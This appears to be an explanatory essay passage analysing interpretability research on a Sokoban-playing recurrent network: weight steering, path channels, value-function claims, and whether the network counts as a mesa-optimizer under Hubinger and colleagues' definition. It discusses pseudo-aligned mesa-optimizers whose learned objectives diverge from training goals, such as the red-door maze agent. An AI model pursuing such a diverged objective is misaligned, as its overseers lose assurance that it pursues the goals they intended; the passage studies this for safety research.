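On the 40×40 level, the activations that represent the plan fade as the path grows, and the network can't extend the path beyond 10 to 15 squares. The researchers multiplied the kernels that carry hidden states into the gates by 1.2, a method they call weight steering. With this change, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and the backtracking level at 40×40, but the activations still faded on much larger levels.

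A small change can have a large effect because it compounds at each square. If each new square received 80% of the activation of the one before, only 3.5% would be left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 would raise the 80% to 96%, leaving 54% after the same distance. Multiplying by 1.4 would raise it to 112%, so activations would grow with distance until tanh capped them, and a mistaken path would be hard to erase. The real network is more complicated, but it fails in a similar way when the factor is too large.

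The paper is inconsistent about that larger factor. The main text of the revised version says that a factor of 1.4 lets the agent solve a 40×40 level. In the appendix, the agent solves that level at 1.2, but at 1.4 it gets stuck in a loop, unable to backtrack, while activations elsewhere on the board change chaotically. The appendix is more likely to be right, since it shows the activations for both cases.

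Weight steering supports the idea that long plans fail because their activations fade, but it is weaker evidence for the role of the path extension kernels specifically. The main text describes the change as scaling up those kernels, but according to the appendix, the researchers scaled all the kernels that update the hidden state. They also tried scaling only the path channels' kernels, which is closer to a direct test of their account, but this worked less well. Perhaps longer paths also need stronger stopping and entity signals, but the researchers did not establish this.

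### Behaviour the account cannot explain

The researchers say they cannot explain two kinds of behaviour. The first is the switching between boxes described earlier. The extension kernels treat each box's path separately, and the winner-takes-all mechanism chooses a direction at a square, not which box to move next.

Second, the network's choice of plan can depend on details that should not matter. Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, sometimes makes the network choose a different plan, and these switches do not track which plan is best. The winner-takes-all mechanism may be partly responsible, since it amplifies a slight preference for one plan until the others are suppressed. That would not explain why an irrelevant obstacle makes the network favour one route at all.

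## The value function and mesa-optimizer claims, June 2025 to 2026

A search needs a way to tell good plans from bad ones. In their June 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the Sokoban network uses its path channels for this. In their view, a number at a given square in a box-right channel indicates both that a box will leave that square to the right and how promising the move is.

FAR.AI's argument for a value function rests on backtracking and the winner-takes-all mechanism. The kernels that spread negative numbers from an obstacle also spread positive ones, so a route segment becomes stronger when it joins another strong one. The activations therefore carry information along a route about how good or bad it is, and determine whether the network keeps it, much as a value function does in a planning program. Other parts of the network can influence the choice by adding to these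 activations or subtracting from them.

The network spreads a plan's value across the squares of the route, and each of its three layers has its own version of that value, whereas a conventional program gives each plan a single value. The activations also keep influencing one another for several ticks, so the researchers describe the value as an equilibrium that the network reaches rather than a number it computes once.

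### Where the analogy breaks down

Reinforcement learning has an exact definition of value to compare this with. Leaving aside any discount for delayed reward, the value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Each step costs 0.1, so every extra push in a route lowers the value of starting it by 0.1. The researchers concede that the path channels do not capture the length of a plan at all.

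The activations also favour some directions for reasons unrelated to reward. In the level with two equally good routes, box-down wins over box-right because the box-down channels reinforce themselves more strongly, although the rules of Sokoban give neither direction an advantage.

The network has an output, the critic, that predicts reward. The researchers guess that it probably counts the active squares in the path channels. This is plausible because more active squares usually mean more pushes still to make, each with its penalty. If they are right, the step penalty affects the predicted reward but not the network's route, because the critic's output is not used to select moves.

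The analogy is also weak at the start of planning. The encoder activates squares ahead of a box before the network has determined whether a route from there reaches a target, so these activations can't measure how good the route is. They are closer to proposals, which later signals strengthen or erase.

### A 13-square route against a 7-square one

The network usually finds the shortest route for a box, even though its path channels do not encode length. It can do this because it completes shorter routes sooner. If each end of a path grows by one square at a time, the two ends of a 7-square route meet after about four extensions, and the ends of a 13-square route meet after about seven. By the time the longer route is complete, the winner-takes-all mechanism has begun to delete it. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that extends all routes at the same pace, also finds the shortest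 route without comparing lengths.

To separate the effect of a route's length from the effect of how quickly the network completes it, the researchers built a level in which a box can reach its target by a 13-square route on the left or a 7-square route on the right. They wrote unfinished versions of both routes into the network's starting hidden state. When each route was two squares short of the target, the network completed both and kept the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one.

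The researchers conclude that the network's "true value" here is to pick the valid plan closer to the target, not the shorter plan. The two trials show that the remaining distance matters and that a shorter route can still lose. But in the first trial neither route was closer to completion, so a preference for the closer one can't explain the result. The researchers attribute that result to the straight extension kernels, which gave the longer route a higher activation when it arrived. A simpler account predicts both results without assuming a preference. The stronger activation wins, and a route that arrives earlier has usually had more time for its activation to grow.

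The first choice was a mistake by the standard of the training reward. The longer route needs about six more pushes, which reduced the reward by 0.6 points, and choosing it saved no planning time. However, the researchers wrote the starting state by hand, so the experiment doesn't show that the network would choose such a detour on an ordinary level. They also describe only one layout. Testing a mirror image of the level would show whether a bias towards the left contributed.

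### What the revision changed

The term "value function" is missing from the title and abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026. In the new abstract, Taufeeque and colleagues describe path channels that store future moves, kernels that extend and prune them, and a "planning-like algorithm". In their conference slides, they make a weaker version of the original claim, saying they can identify "sort of a value function". On the same slide, they still call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. In June 2025, they had based that label on the network's planning process and its learned value function, so doubts about the value function also weaken the case for the label.

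The revision also added evidence from four more networks. Labelling all their channels by hand would have been slow, so the researchers wrote a program to do it. The program labels a channel as a path channel if its activations predict a box's or the agent's future moves in some direction with an AUC above 0.95. On the original network, it identified the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%, which reflects both missed channels and false positives. It found 31 box channels and 7 agent channels there, while the hand labelling had 20 box channels, 10 agent channels and 29 combined channels. The four new networks had 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels each.

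The straight extension kernels, averaged over these channels, have a similar form in every network, and the winner-takes-all pattern appears in most of them. Taufeeque and colleagues report no interventions on the new networks, such as editing a path channel to redirect the agent or removing the negative values that cause backtracking. The four networks therefore show that training tends to produce similar channels and weights, but the evidence that these parts control the agent's play still comes from one network.

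The researchers also looked at when the winner-takes-all pattern appears during training. At each saved stage, they measured the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves (self) and to the channels for other directions (cross), and computed

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

The measure equals +1 whenever the self weight is positive and the cross weight is negative, so that each direction reinforces itself and inhibits the others. The size of the weights doesn't matter: 0.001 and −0.001 give the same result as 0.5 and −0.2, which are roughly the values at the end of training. The measure was about −1 for the first 10 million steps, when both weights were close to zero, and reached +1 at about 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. By then the weights had the right signs, but their strength continued to grow. The timing is consistent with the 2024 finding that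 thinking steps were already useful within the first 70 million steps, although it does not show that one caused the other.

### The definition of a mesa-optimizer

The term "mesa-optimizer" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer produced by another optimizer, normally the training process. The training process selects networks by the base objective, which for the Sokoban network is expected reward. The mesa-objective is the objective the network's own search uses to select plans.

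The definition concerns a system's internal structure, so a system doesn't qualify just by getting good results. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. The cap's designer did the optimizing. A network could likewise play Sokoban well without searching, by using rules of thumb that training selected.

They also offer a simple model of when training will favour a network that searches. Suppose an environment contains N situations, each of which needs a different policy. Training has a total of P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of possible policies. It can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of optimization for itself in each situation. The rest goes into tuning the policy for all N situations, so each receives

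(P − f(x)) / N + x

An extra bit of internal search adds 1 to this total and subtracts f′(x)/N, where f′(x) is the amount of optimization needed to build it. The extra bit is worth adding as long as f′(x) is less than N. More varied environments have a larger N, so they favour search. The network trained on 900,000 Sokoban levels and has fewer than 1.3 million weights, which leaves little room to store a solution for each level. But the levels share rules and recurring patterns, so the effective N is much smaller than 900,000. Hubinger and colleagues also expected memory that carries over between steps to favour search, and a DRC has this kind of memory.

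### Does the network search?

The evidence for search is the strongest part of the case. The network abandons one of two open routes and backtracks from dead ends, and the researchers' interventions stopped both behaviors.

The 2025 study largely answers a doubt about the earlier work, which was that extra thinking time might only let the network extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network without memory would. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had shown that the internal plan improves with more computation, which could result from either search or feature extraction. The 2025 study shows that the network uses some of that computation to keep certain candidate moves and discard others. These candidate moves are still features in a sense, because the search consists entirely of repeated convolutions. The case studies do not show how much of the overall gain from thinking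 steps comes from backtracking, from longer extension or from something else.

The search is narrower than a conventional planner's, because the network does not generate complete solutions, with every push in order, and score each one. Hubinger and colleagues' definition still covers this kind of search, since it allows a search over plans "or similar".

### Does it represent an objective?

The objective is harder to find. Some channels mark the targets, and the encoder starts a path segment behind each target, so the network represents where boxes should go. The path activations distinguish routes that reach a target from routes that hit a wall. Together these parts make the network search for routes from boxes to targets. Whether they count as an explicitly represented objective function depends on how strictly one reads the definition. No single component takes a plan and returns its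 score, and the same activations both represent the plan and score it.

A more direct test would be to change the goal without changing the rest of the network. For example, researchers could edit the target channels to move a target to an empty square, and check whether the network plans a route to that square and avoids the old one. The edits to the path channels changed the plan directly, so they do not test this.

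A system can also plan without maximizing a utility, that is, without ranking outcomes on one consistent scale and choosing the highest. The 2025 evidence supports this objection. In the two trials with the 13-square and 7-square routes, the routes and their consequences stayed the same, but the network's choice changed with how much of each route it had already filled in. A system that ranked the finished routes on a fixed scale would have made the same choice both times. The network's unexplained changes of plan after an irrelevant obstacle changes shape also support the objection.

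### The gap from the training objective

Mesa-optimizers are a safety concern because their mesa-objective can differ from the base objective, but the definition doesn't require a difference. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not reliably elsewhere. In their example, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red and learns to look for red things instead of doors. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it would navigate competently to the red objects.

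Taufeeque and colleagues regard the missing step penalty as a gap of this kind and call it benign. An observer of ordinary play would probably infer that short routes are part of the network's goal, since it usually takes them. Hubinger and colleagues call a goal inferred from behaviour the behavioural objective, and distinguish it from the goal that the system's search uses. In the hand-written starting state, the two goals diverged, but the box still had a route to its target. The network took a longer route to the intended goal, whereas the agent in the red-door example pursues a different goal.

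### How much the label means

The FAR.AI researchers say their work establishes that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The word "agentic" distinguishes their network from an earlier candidate. In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues argued that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to solve a regression problem internally. Given pairs of inputs and outputs, such a network fits a linear rule to them and uses it to predict the next output. Taufeeque and colleagues accept this as mesa-optimization of the regression error but consider it hardly agentic, whereas a Sokoban player acts on a world over many steps to bring about a particular state. Since agency is not part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, this contrast supports a claim to the first agentic mesa-optimizer but not to the first mesa-optimizer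 overall.

Garriga-Alonso considered even FAR.AI's earlier maze network technically a learned optimizer, because it can connect any two points in a maze, but thought its range of goals too limited for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. Its mazes have exactly one route between any two points, so the network never has to choose between solutions. The Sokoban network is a better example of a mesa-optimizer because it learned from reward instead of from pictures of correct routes, and it chooses between routes that both work. It still pursues only one kind of goal, getting boxes onto targets.

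Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, which would make it hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer. The Sokoban network meets their definition if a set of target markers and a rule for comparing routes count as an explicit objective. A stricter reading requires a separate function that scores plans, and on that reading the researchers have demonstrated a learned search but not a mesa-optimizer.

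### Other networks and automated research

The findings may not carry over to other systems. The researchers studied one architecture on one game, and note that a transformer or a different recurrent network might learn another algorithm. The DRC's grid of memory cells matches the Sokoban board square by square, which makes it natural to store a plan as a map, and a language model has no such map. Taufeeque and colleagues cite some evidence of look-ahead in other networks. It includes work on strong chess networks, such as *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), and studies of language models that anticipate later words when they write poetry or solve simple block-stacking problems. Those studies identify particular mechanisms, so they do not show whether the networks compare and discard plans as the DRC does.

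The ICLR slides propose the Sokoban network as a possible test case for automating interpretability research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung tried something similar with the earlier probing work. They gave AI agents a trained network that plays a box-pushing game and asked whether it forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour. Six agents worked without internet access in Station, an environment where they choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. A language model graded their reports against 11 findings from the 2025 paper by Bush, Chung and colleagues.

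Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings, or 75.8%. Two other automated research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. The original paper may have been in the language models' training data, since it had been public for more than a year. But AI Scientist-v2, one of the other two systems, used the same models as Station, so memorization alone is unlikely to explain Station's high score. The agents did best at finding representations of future moves and worse at using them to alter the network's behaviour. They also missed the finding that plans grow from both ends, which FAR.AI later traced to specific kernels.
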